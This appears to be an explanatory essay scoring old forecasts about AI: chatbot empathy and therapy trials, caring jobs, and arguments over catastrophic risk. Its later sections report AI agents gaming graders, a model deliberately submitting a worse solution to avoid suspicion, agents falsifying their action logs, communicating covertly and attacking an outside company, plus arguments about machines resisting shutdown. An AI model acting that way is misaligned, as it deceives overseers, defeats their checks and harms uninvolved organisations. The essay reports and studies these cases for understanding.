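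Outside the laboratory, many people have accepted support from machines. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five gets emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

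The health policy organisation KFF (2026) asked a broader question and got higher figures. In its poll, 16% of American adults, and 28% of those under 30, had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. Of these users, 85% were at least somewhat satisfied, though only 27% were very satisfied. Some users had little alternative. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to have asked AI about their mental health. About a fifth of people who had used AI for any health question said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a doctor.

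Lee's example about cancer is harder to judge, because reading a reply on a forum is very different from hearing a diagnosis. KFF found that 19% of adults had used AI to explain a test result or diagnosis. Of those who had used AI for health questions, 28% said a major reason was that they got their results before they could talk to a doctor. Some of them have very probably learned from a chatbot that a result was bad, but Lee may still be right that almost everyone would prefer to hear it from a doctor.

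Whether Lee's forecast held up depends on which of two reasonable meanings "reject" has. The experiments mostly support the weaker one, that people value empathy less once they know it came from a machine, and prefer a person's. The forecast was wrong if "reject" means that people refuse a machine's empathy or get nothing from it.

### Does a chatbot's support help?

A reply can seem caring without helping, so we also need trials that measure symptoms to support the ratings. The first trial of a mental-health chatbot came out in 2017, the year before Lee's TED talk. Students who used the chatbot, Woebot, for two weeks became less depressed than students who only received information, by about 0.44 standard deviations, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Their anxiety did not improve significantly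 more than the other group's.

Trials since then have given similar results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 participants. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations compared with control groups but had no measurable effect on anxiety. Eight of the ten, including Woebot, chose from prepared replies instead of writing their own. The benefit may therefore come more from the exercises, such as questioning gloomy thoughts, than from any empathy in the machine.

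Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, does write its own replies. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, report a trial with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Researchers randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives the average improvements among users:

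| Group | Measure | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | Symptoms | 51% |
| Generalised anxiety | Symptoms | 31% |
| Risk of an eating disorder | Concerns about body image and weight | 19% |

These percentages include any recovery that would have happened anyway, but users in all three groups improved significantly more than the people on the waiting list. Users spent about six hours with Therabot on average and reported as much trust and cooperation as patients usually report with human therapists. This is direct evidence against the idea that people can't form such a bond with something they know is a machine.

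The trial does not show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, or which part of the treatment worked. It compared Therabot with a waiting list, where people get no attention, and Heinz and colleagues call for comparisons with an equal amount of in-person therapy. A small trial by Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025), suggests that tone matters. They divided 60 Afghan women among ordinary GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to listen supportively and without judgement, and a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell significantly more in the group that used the supportive version, and its members also found the chatbot more empathic.

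The benefits may not last. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an analysis that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months. It also cites another analysis, which found that only 16% of the interventions using language models had been rigorously tested for effectiveness.

Chatbots can also do harm. During the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. People who confide in ordinary chatbots have no clinical team watching. Festor and colleagues cite reports of chatbots that encouraged suicide or took on sexual roles with minors, and note that companies have designed many of these products to keep people talking. These reports show that serious harm happens, but they don't establish how often.

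A sympathetic tone may make bad advice harder to spot. In one of the studies in Richter's review, physicians identified a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful, but patients could not pick them out and rated them highly. (The human experts in that study gave more harmful advice than ChatGPT did.)

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults for *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*. They found that 39% thought chatbots did more to hurt lonely people who used them for support, and 19% thought they did more to help. Adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, were the most likely to think they did more to hurt, at 49%. These are opinions about other people's experiences, and they contrast with the high satisfaction that users report about their own.

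### Do machines feel anything?

To illustrate the difference between people and machines, Lee contrasted the Go champion Ke Jie, who wept during a match against AlphaGo, with the program, which "felt no happiness from winning". He may well be right, but nobody can check the claim because there is no agreed test for whether a machine has feelings.

A chatbot's words can't show whether it feels empathy. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of sympathy, so a model would produce sympathetic sentences whether or not it felt anything. Better empathic writing since 2018 is therefore no evidence against Lee. It can't test Gelernter's view that no computer can be happy either.

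Studies can test a related claim, that a machine without feelings could not make people feel understood. Wenger and colleagues assume that AI has no emotions, yet their participants felt more heard by it. The users in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) doubted that chatbots could care about them but still credited chatbots with understanding them, for example when one remembered a detail or recognised a feeling they had not mentioned. Lee treated empathy as worth having only if the feeling behind it was real, but many users evidently do not.

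### Are caring jobs safe?

Lee's forecast that caring workers would be spared has not failed so far, and neither has Autor's. Lee's runs until roughly 2034, like his forecast of job losses, and Autor's, which covers the "next few decades", runs longer.

The clearest supporting figure is that the number of American personal care aides nearly doubled between 2013 and 2018. But aides are a poor guide to the prospects of therapists, nurses and teachers, because much of an aide's work is physical. Howick's examples of what AI cannot do, such as holding a frightened child's hand during a painful procedure, also require being in the room. That requirement protects nurses and nannies much more than therapists who work by text message or telephone.

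For now, chatbots seem to reach many people who would not otherwise be seeing a therapist. Dartmouth reports that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, and almost three quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment. With so much unmet need, chatbots could do a lot of work before therapists ran short of patients. In KFF's poll, 42% of the people who had asked AI about their mental health later saw a professional, but the poll does not establish how many of the rest would have done so without a chatbot.

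Even if caring jobs survive, Lee's reason for expecting this has largely failed. He thought they were safe because machines could not supply empathy, but machines can now supply at least the written kind. These jobs are still protected because they involve physical work, staff are scarce, people prefer a human, and someone must take responsibility when a patient is in danger. Autor's version has aged better because he argued only that social and routine tasks were hard to separate within a job. That can remain true even if machines can do some of the social tasks.

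In his TED talk, Lee listed radiologists among the workers AI would gradually replace, but within a year he listed doctors among those not at risk. Radiologists have kept their jobs, though mostly for reasons that have little to do with compassion.

### Creative work

Lee was more clearly wrong about what machines could create. He wrote in Time that AI "cannot invent, like scientists, novelists and artists can". One counterexample would be enough to refute that, and AI's new theorems provide many, even though people chose the problems. AI may have taken longer to match people at fiction. Festor and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which readers found stories by people more empathic than stories by AI, regardless of who they thought had written them. In the arts, ordinary people have taken up AI tools quickly, and 24% of American adults now use chatbots to make or edit images or videos. Lee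 also predicted that AI would become a great tool for artists, musicians, writers and scientists, which fits the evidence better than his claim that it could not create. His forecast that creative jobs are safe, like his forecast about caring jobs, runs for about another eight years.

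## How well did the dismissals of catastrophic risk age?

People who dismissed catastrophic risk in the 2010s thought that AI would not cause a disaster in the near future, and it has not. Their reasons have aged less well. Machines learned to use language and to work alone for hours much sooner than most of these sceptics expected. Several of their arguments were also about machines with evil intentions, but the academics who warned of catastrophe mostly worried about machines pursuing badly chosen goals. Some prominent researchers have since become more worried, but others have not.

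### What the sceptics argued

Brooks's November 2014 Robohub essay was the bluntest dismissal. He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that, with spectacular luck, 30 years of work might produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard", and that robots with such AI would be useful tools with no serious awareness of people. He argued that an evil machine would need an intent to harm and an understanding of human goals, motives and behaviour, and that deep learning provided neither.

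In his Edge essay two months later, Brooks argued that people were alarmed because they saw a machine perform one task well and assumed it had the wider competence of a person who could do the same. His example was a chess program that could beat any human player but could not explain why a move was good and did not know that it was playing a game. He wrote that expecting runaway AI because image recognition had improved was like expecting warp drive because a car engine had become more efficient.

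Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, made the best-known comparison at a conference in March 2015. He said that killer robots might exist in the far future, but that he did not work on preventing them for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He wanted universities, companies and governments to discuss how machines affect jobs instead.

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books in October 2014. He argued that computers only manipulate symbols and have no beliefs, desires or motives, so a computer could not set out to destroy people for its own reasons, although a person could program one to kill. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote in Aeon in 2016 that true AI was logically possible but utterly implausible, and that worrying about it was an irresponsible distraction.

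The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in his answer to the Edge question that nightmare scenarios about AI project the psychology of a domineering male onto intelligence. He wrote that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal and does not determine what the goal is. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he added that people clever enough to build a very powerful machine would hardly give it control of the world without testing it first.

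### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni tried to answer Bostrom with survey data. In March 2016, AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, sent 193 of its fellows a one-question survey on his behalf. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results.

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
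|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Nobody chose the answer that superintelligence would arrive within 10 years, and it had not arrived by March 2026. The other answers can't be judged yet, because the 10-to-25-year period runs until 2041.

The subtitle of Etzioni's article claimed that few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell objected in MIT Technology Review that he had not asked the experts that question. Müller and Bostrom had put it to the most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity overall. Only 29 people replied, so this is weak evidence, but it does address whether experts saw AI as a threat. Dafoe and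 Russell also pointed out that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

His figures are not very reassuring even about timing. If each fellow was equally likely to be right, the chance of superintelligence by 2041 was 7.5%, which is high for something that might be catastrophic.

Dafoe and Russell's historical example was weaker. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be wrong about a future technology, but experts have also doubted many technologies that never worked.

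In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but did not say why a danger more than 25 years away should be ignored. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

Between Etzioni's poll and his article, Grace and colleagues ran a better survey, which asked machine-learning researchers how advanced AI would turn out. Few may have thought a catastrophe likely, but the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the outcome would be extremely bad.

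### Scoring the premises

None of these sceptics gave a probability of catastrophe, and a decade without a catastrophe barely helps us tell a small risk from a tiny one. The premises of their arguments are easier to check.

| Premise | Main proponents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Machines have no goals of their own | Searle, Brooks, the 2016 Stanford panel | Mixed for behaviour, still open for intent |
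| The necessary advances are centuries away | Brooks | Failed for several advances, still open for the rest |
| Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate | Pinker | Borne out, but it does not rule out the danger |
| People will keep control | Pinker | Mixed |
| The worry distracts from present harms | Ng, Floridi | Failed for public concern, still open for money and policy |

### Do machines have goals of their own?

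The 2016 Stanford panel, which included Brooks and Etzioni, made the most testable version of this claim. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It added that nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. Eric Horvitz, whose endowment pays for the project, quoted both statements in his presentation *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016). According to his slides, the panel's task was to look 15 years ahead, so "near future" can reasonably mean until about 2030.

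In 2014, Brooks's best example of a machine with intentions was the Roomba, his former company's robot vacuum cleaner. It went out on a schedule, found its way around moved furniture, and circled over a dirty patch until it no longer detected the sound of dirt in its suction system. But it treated a person like any other obstacle, and had no concept of houses or of its job of cleaning them.

An AI agent of 2026 is usually a language model running in a loop. A person gives it a written goal. The model proposes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, and other software carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action, and the loop can continue for hours without further prompting. Unlike the Roomba, the model can describe what the job is for and who wants it done.

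These agents can complete some software and research tasks that would take a skilled person several hours, and Axiom's system has sometimes solved an open mathematical problem after working on it for about a day.

Agents also adopt intermediate goals that nobody gave them. For instance, the two models in Epoch AI's test repeated their training runs until they got a higher score by chance.

The panel's forecast therefore has a mixed record so far. Software can now pursue a goal for hours and choose its own steps, which no software could do in 2016. But even a day is hardly "long-term", and "self-sustaining" poorly describes a goal that a person sets and that usually lapses when the run ends. An agent that kept one aim for months against its owners' wishes would clearly refute the forecast.

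Whether an agent has intent in Brooks's sense is a separate question that its behaviour cannot settle. Brooks wrote of "wants" and "sentient volitional intelligence". Searle would have denied that a machine had desires even if it behaved exactly like a person, so no machine's achievements could prove him wrong. It is also unclear how anyone would recognise a lizard's intentionality in a program that writes software but has no body.

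Sceptics still have a good reply to the evidence about agents. They can argue that an agent's goal comes from the user, its persistence from the loop that keeps running the model, and its bad behaviour from training. A misbehaving agent is then faulty software, which engineers can stop and repair. Floridi developed a related view in a 2023 paper, which described language models as a form of agency without intelligence, able to act successfully without understanding anything.

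But this reply gives up much of the original reassurance. Searle and Brooks had argued that machines were safe because they wanted nothing. If a machine can act effectively without wanting anything, its lack of desires does not make it safe. Dafoe and Russell had written in 2016 that the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". They worried about people deploying a system more intelligent than those who had specified its objectives, with results that might be unpredictable and irreversible. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described this problem in 1960, and it would exist whether or not the system felt or intended anything.

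### Were the missing advances centuries away?

Brooks made this premise easier to score by listing what a malevolent AI would need and what deep learning lacked.

| What Brooks found missing in 2014 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Knowing that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders | Language models can explain this easily |
| Explaining what it knows, what follows from it, and what would follow if it were false | Language models can do this in writing, though not always reliably |
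| Understanding human goals, motives and behaviour | Good enough for chatbots to make many people feel understood |
| Dexterous hands or other tools that outdo people's | Agents use software tools well, but robot hands are still much worse than human ones |
| Intent | Disputed |

Brooks argued that deep learning did little or nothing to provide the abilities in the first three rows, but language models, which are deep networks, had most of them within about ten years. His chess example has also aged poorly. Explaining a program's moves in a game to a layperson was a milestone in the 2016 survey, and Levermore judged that ChatGPT could do it.

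Brooks also thought it unlikely that more computing would "magically" produce machines that understood the world. He underestimated what it could achieve. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports the latest Stanford panel's first conclusion, that ever more computing and data powered the main advances of the past five years. The panel thinks this approach is now running short of computing and data, so Brooks may still be right that it will not produce everything on his list.

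The second-to-last row also supports his view. Useful robot hands have improved very slowly, and if an AI needed them to threaten people, the danger would still be distant. But Brooks wrote "dexterous hands and/or other tools", and an agent with internet access and other people's passwords can do damage without hands.

Brooks's estimate of "centuries" also conflicted with his own evidence. He cited an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than anyone else and tended to name a date 15 to 25 years away. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", and called the time scale "a completely open question". If so, he had no better grounds for expecting centuries than other people had for expecting decades. His Edge essay gives a similar warning against confidence, recalling that many researchers had wrongly been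 sure there was no future in backpropagation, the method behind deep learning.

Brooks's distinction between performance and competence is still useful. AI can prove new theorems and still fail at routine programming, so inferring general competence from the theorems would be the mistake he described. But he used the distinction to predict that competence was very far away, and models gained a good deal of it as their performance improved.

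### Would machines seek power, and would people stop them?

Pinker was right that an intelligent system need not want power. Models that prove theorems ordinarily do what people ask and show no general tendency to try to dominate them, and even one such model is enough to support his point.

Bostrom agreed with him about this. In *Superintelligence* he argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. He feared that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would seek resources or resist being switched off because this would help it reach that goal. Pinker's argument removes one reason for expecting conflict, the idea that clever machines would inherit human ambition, but it does not address Bostrom's reason.

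Pinker's second argument, about testing, depends on how careful people are. Companies do test their models before release, as he expected, and they can still switch them off. However, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that in some tests, frontier models have crossed the intended boundaries of the test environment and affected real systems.

People have also been quick to give agents access. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a February 2026 meeting that agents could now operate for extended periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another, all of which reduced human oversight. Companies can hand over control a little at a time because each step is useful, even if Pinker is right that nobody would knowingly hand the world to an untested machine.

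*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best current case that people will stay in control of AI. It argues that people can control a machine without outthinking it, by limiting its access, monitoring and auditing it, and building in ways to shut it down, as they do with other dangerous technology. It also argues that a system would have to work reliably on unimportant tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The failures in 2026 are evidence against relying on any one of these safeguards, but weaker evidence against the whole argument, because people noticed the failures and no lasting loss of control followed.

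In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned of serious risks, and a series of industry statements called for slower development, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). The executives know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but a warning about a product's power can also advertise it.

### Did the worry distract from present harms?

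Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this premise in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, participants who read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public concern, but it cannot show whether governments and donors spent money on distant risks that they would otherwise have spent on present ones.

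AI100, the project behind the 2016 Stanford panel, publishes a report every five years and also kept its focus on present harms. Its *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021) covers loss of control and autonomous weapons in a few sentences, and the rest is about biased decisions, disinformation and medical errors.

One of its medical examples shows why the two kinds of harm are hard to separate. American health systems used a program to find patients who would benefit from extra care. Its designers had excluded race, but they used each patient's predicted cost of care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Care for Black patients cost $1,800 less per year on average than care for other patients with the same medical needs, so the program underestimated how ill they were. The program did what its designers had specified rather than what they wanted. Russell and Dafoe feared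 the same kind of mistake in a far more capable system, so research on one problem may help with the other.

Ng also argued that the worry was a distraction because nobody could yet do anything useful about such a remote problem. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng's argument has aged badly because laboratories now have real systems to study. They can measure how often a model games its tests or exceeds its instructions, and try to train it not to.

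### What the sceptics got right

AI has not caused a global catastrophe, and some early warnings were premature. In November 2014 Musk wrote in a comment on Edge, which he soon deleted, that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. Five years later, nothing like that had happened. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Brooks was also right that the image classifiers of 2014, which had started much of the alarm, were no threat.

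The sceptics were also right to object to the popular picture of AI. Newspapers illustrated articles about AI with killer robots from films, and Brooks's essay mostly attacks the idea of murderous robots. The essay holds up well as an answer to films, but it is much less effective against Bostrom and Russell, who did not think a machine had to be evil to be dangerous.

The 2016 panel's statement that AI was not an "imminent" threat to humankind has held up for ten years. It was a cautious statement in a report about city life, and the panel did not try to estimate the risk of extinction over the century. Grosz and Stone (2018) wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that the panel had meant to start conversations about how society might shape and share the technology.

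### Who changed their minds

In *On being wrong about AI*, published in December 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave an unusually full account of his own mistake. In a 2009 podcast he had accepted that superhuman AI was possible, but said that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. He defended himself in part, arguing that hardly anyone had foreseen that simply enlarging neural networks would work so well, and that he still knew of no principle that should have told him. By his own account he changed his mind during the pandemic, once he saw the evidence, and then took a position at OpenAI to work on safety.

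Aaronson's explanation also fits Brooks. Aaronson had thought he was being as uncertain as possible, but he demanded proof only from people who predicted dramatic change and otherwise assumed things would stay much the same. Someone who really has no idea when a technology will arrive should assign some probability to it arriving soon.

Aaronson did not become a pessimist. He gave about a 2% chance to one classic scenario in which a superintelligent machine destroys humanity in pursuit of a trivial goal, such as making paperclips. He joked that this was the geometric mean of the 50% his most worried friends would consider sane and the 0.1% his other friends would (√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022). He thought AI was much more likely to play some part in a catastrophe with several causes, such as a nuclear war.

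Some experts who replied to his post had been equally surprised. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, wrote that the theory of 2010 had suggested that no method could achieve such progress in the foreseeable future. Ernest Davis, a long-standing AI researcher, had not seen the boom coming in 2010, 2016 or even 2019. Yet he still put the chance of an AI-driven apocalypse in the next 200 years below 1%, while admitting that his predictions weren't worth much.

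Hinton's change of mind got the most attention. In 2015 he told The New Yorker that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and told The New York Times that he no longer thought smarter-than-human machines were at least 30 to 50 years away. He then suggested 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. Although he had expected too much of AI in radiology, he came to think he had underestimated its progress in general.

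Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, made a similar shift. He told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that human-level AI, which researchers had thought decades or even centuries away, might come within a few years or a couple of decades. He has since led an international scientific report on AI safety. Both he and Hinton had thought the problem remote, though neither had dismissed it as Brooks did.

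The AI100 reports show a similar change in a more official setting. AI100's organisers had never treated loss of control as absurd. According to Horvitz, loss of control was one of 18 topics in the 2014 founding memo, and an earlier panel he organised in 2008 and 2009 had disagreed about superintelligence but recommended research on controlling AI's behaviour. The first AI100 panel saw no imminent threat in 2016, but in 2021 the second called losing meaningful control over AI systems "more concerning" as they became more capable and more widely used.

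*Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a 12-person panel chaired by Michael Wooldridge, a professor at Oxford, published the study's third report on 10 November 2026. According to Smith, one of its 12 main conclusions is that risks which used to look like "pure science fiction" have started to appear, and that older ethical problems need more attention. Another is that powerful AI systems might cause real harm in cybersecurity. The 12 conclusions include no prediction of human extinction and no probability of catastrophe. The panel also wrote that even five years earlier, few people had predicted what state AI would be in, and that the report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

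The tone has clearly changed since 2016, and a mainstream panel now takes seriously some risks that its predecessor set aside. But different people wrote the two reports, so the change doesn't show that Brooks or Etzioni has changed his mind.

Surveys suggest that ordinary researchers came to expect human-level AI 13 years sooner but did not, on the whole, think it more likely to end in disaster. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median researcher in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median in the 2016 survey was also 5%, though for a slightly different question. The 2023 mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

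More recent evidence suggests greater concern, though researchers were asked different questions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. In a survey that Sandle (2026) described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

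Several well-known sceptics kept their position after ChatGPT. Ng wrote in late 2023 that he could not see how AI posed any meaningful risk of extinction, and that the arguments for it were too vague to test. LeCun told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of such a threat was nonsense and that current AI was less intelligent than a cat. Brooks publishes annual scorecards for his 2018 list of predictions, but not for his 2014 essay. In the list, he predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048, which fits his remark about the lizard.

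In November 2026, Pinker signed a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster development. His signature is not evidence that he has changed his mind, because a person can object to a company's conduct without believing that AI may destroy humanity.

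## How well did the warnings of catastrophic risk age?

People who warned about AI in the 2010s correctly described several ways it would misbehave. In 2026, AI agents cheated on tests, exceeded their instructions and attacked computers unrelated to their tasks. Warnings that gave a date were less accurate. Nobody yet knows whether an AI could escape human control and cause a global disaster.

### What the warnings claimed

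Nick Bostrom made the fullest argument for catastrophic risk in *Superintelligence*. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) credits the book with a huge influence on elite opinion about the risk. Like Pinker, Bostrom held that intelligence does not determine a machine's goals, so a machine far cleverer than any person could still aim only to make as many paperclips as possible.

The paperclip machine would have reasons to gather resources and to avoid being switched off or given a different goal, since each of these would lead to more paperclips. These are instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help with almost any other aim.

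He also thought that events might move too fast for people to correct their mistakes. He called the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff" and considered it unlikely to last decades. A machine able to improve its own design would produce a version better at making improvements, and so on, until one project was too far ahead for anyone to stop. Testing might not help, because a weak system could behave well until it was strong enough to pursue its own goals without being stopped.

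Stuart Russell made a narrower argument on Edge in November 2014, which he summarized, in a line Grace and colleagues quote, as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The objective people give a machine usually covers only some of what they care about. If it depends on *k* out of *n* variables, the best solution often pushes the others to extreme values. For example, a system told only to cut a power station's costs would spend less on pollution filters.

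Hawking and Musk were much less specific. Hawking's picture of a machine redesigning itself ever faster is a short version of Bostrom's takeoff, and Musk described no mechanism when he spoke of summoning a demon. But Musk gave dates, while Bostrom's and Russell's arguments did not depend on any.

In June 2016, the machine-learning researchers Amodei, Olah and colleagues treated AI risk as an engineering problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They thought talk of superintelligence often led to needless speculation. They described five kinds of accident that could happen with ordinary methods and that researchers could already study.

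Two years later, 26 researchers, including Amodei, published a report on deliberate harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) considered what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

| Claim | Made by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A capable machine can have aims its makers would reject | Bostrom | Borne out for current models |
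| Machines will game their objectives, and do so more as they become more complex | Russell, Amodei and colleagues | Borne out |
| Ordinary goals will lead machines to seek access and resources and to resist shutdown | Bostrom | Mixed |
| People will use AI for fraud, fake media and hacking | Brundage and colleagues | Mixed, because the methods were right but some came late |
| Something seriously dangerous will happen within five years, or ten at most | Musk | Failed |
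| AI will improve itself too fast for people to respond | Bostrom, Hawking | Still open |
| AI could end the human race | Bostrom, Hawking | Still open |

### The 2016 list of accidents

Amodei and colleagues illustrated their five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Four of the five closely match incidents from 2026.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Closest event in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
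| Side effects, or damage to things the objective leaves out | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | Agents attacked outside organisations while trying to pass a test |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Agents tried to fool the software that scored them |
| Oversight that costs too much to do thoroughly | Throw away something valuable because it can't ask about every object | Investigators had to leave much of the reading of agents' records to unreliable AI |
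| Unsafe exploration, or harm done while trying things out | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | No clear case |
| Conditions that differ from those in training | Use office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Claude models treated the real internet as part of a simulation |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came closest to making a forecast when it discussed reward hacking, which it said was "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". One reason was that a complicated system has more flaws to exploit. Another was that designers often have to reward an imperfect measure, such as how much cleaning fluid a robot uses, and the measure stops being useful once a machine pursues it hard enough. An agent with a wide range of actions might also tamper with whatever calculates its reward. Programs were already exploiting glitches to win video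 games, but the paper said the problem might become more severe in agents that worked for longer.

Measuring how far a model works for its score is hard because a model that aims to satisfy its users usually behaves the same way as one that aims to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to separate these motives. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

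One copy of an early version of OpenAI's o3 model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and it broke the promise 40% of the time. Another copy had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and it broke the promise 24% of the time. For a version from late in the same training run, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap between the two rates, which measures how strongly the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behavior, grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

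This supports the 2016 forecast well, since the tendency grew during the kind of training that Amodei's group had worried about. But these versions had received no safety training, so they were not what customers used, and the size of the trend varied from test to test. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues examined an open model that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The two models differed far more in what they pursued than in how capable they were, which illustrates on a small scale Bostrom's point about intelligence and goals.

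Models also cheat when nobody has set out to make them do so. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, announced that it had found cheating in all its tests of models' hacking abilities, according to its list of research. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case Anthropic documented, in which a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

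### The break-ins of 2026

The largest known incident began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some exercises were accidentally impossible to solve, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed.

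About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise. But they had wrongly inferred from a paper about the exercises that the scoring software would also check how they got the answer. Hundreds divided up the work of deceiving or altering the software. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the software worked.

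Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the records it evaluated, all of them small trials. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote in a short summary with the same title as the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" and that most of the tampering was meant for the scorer. An excerpt on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, shows that at least one agent called the attack malicious in its reasoning and refused to take part.

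The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, covered only one week of activity, and relied on AI agents to read most of the records because there were too many for people to read. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

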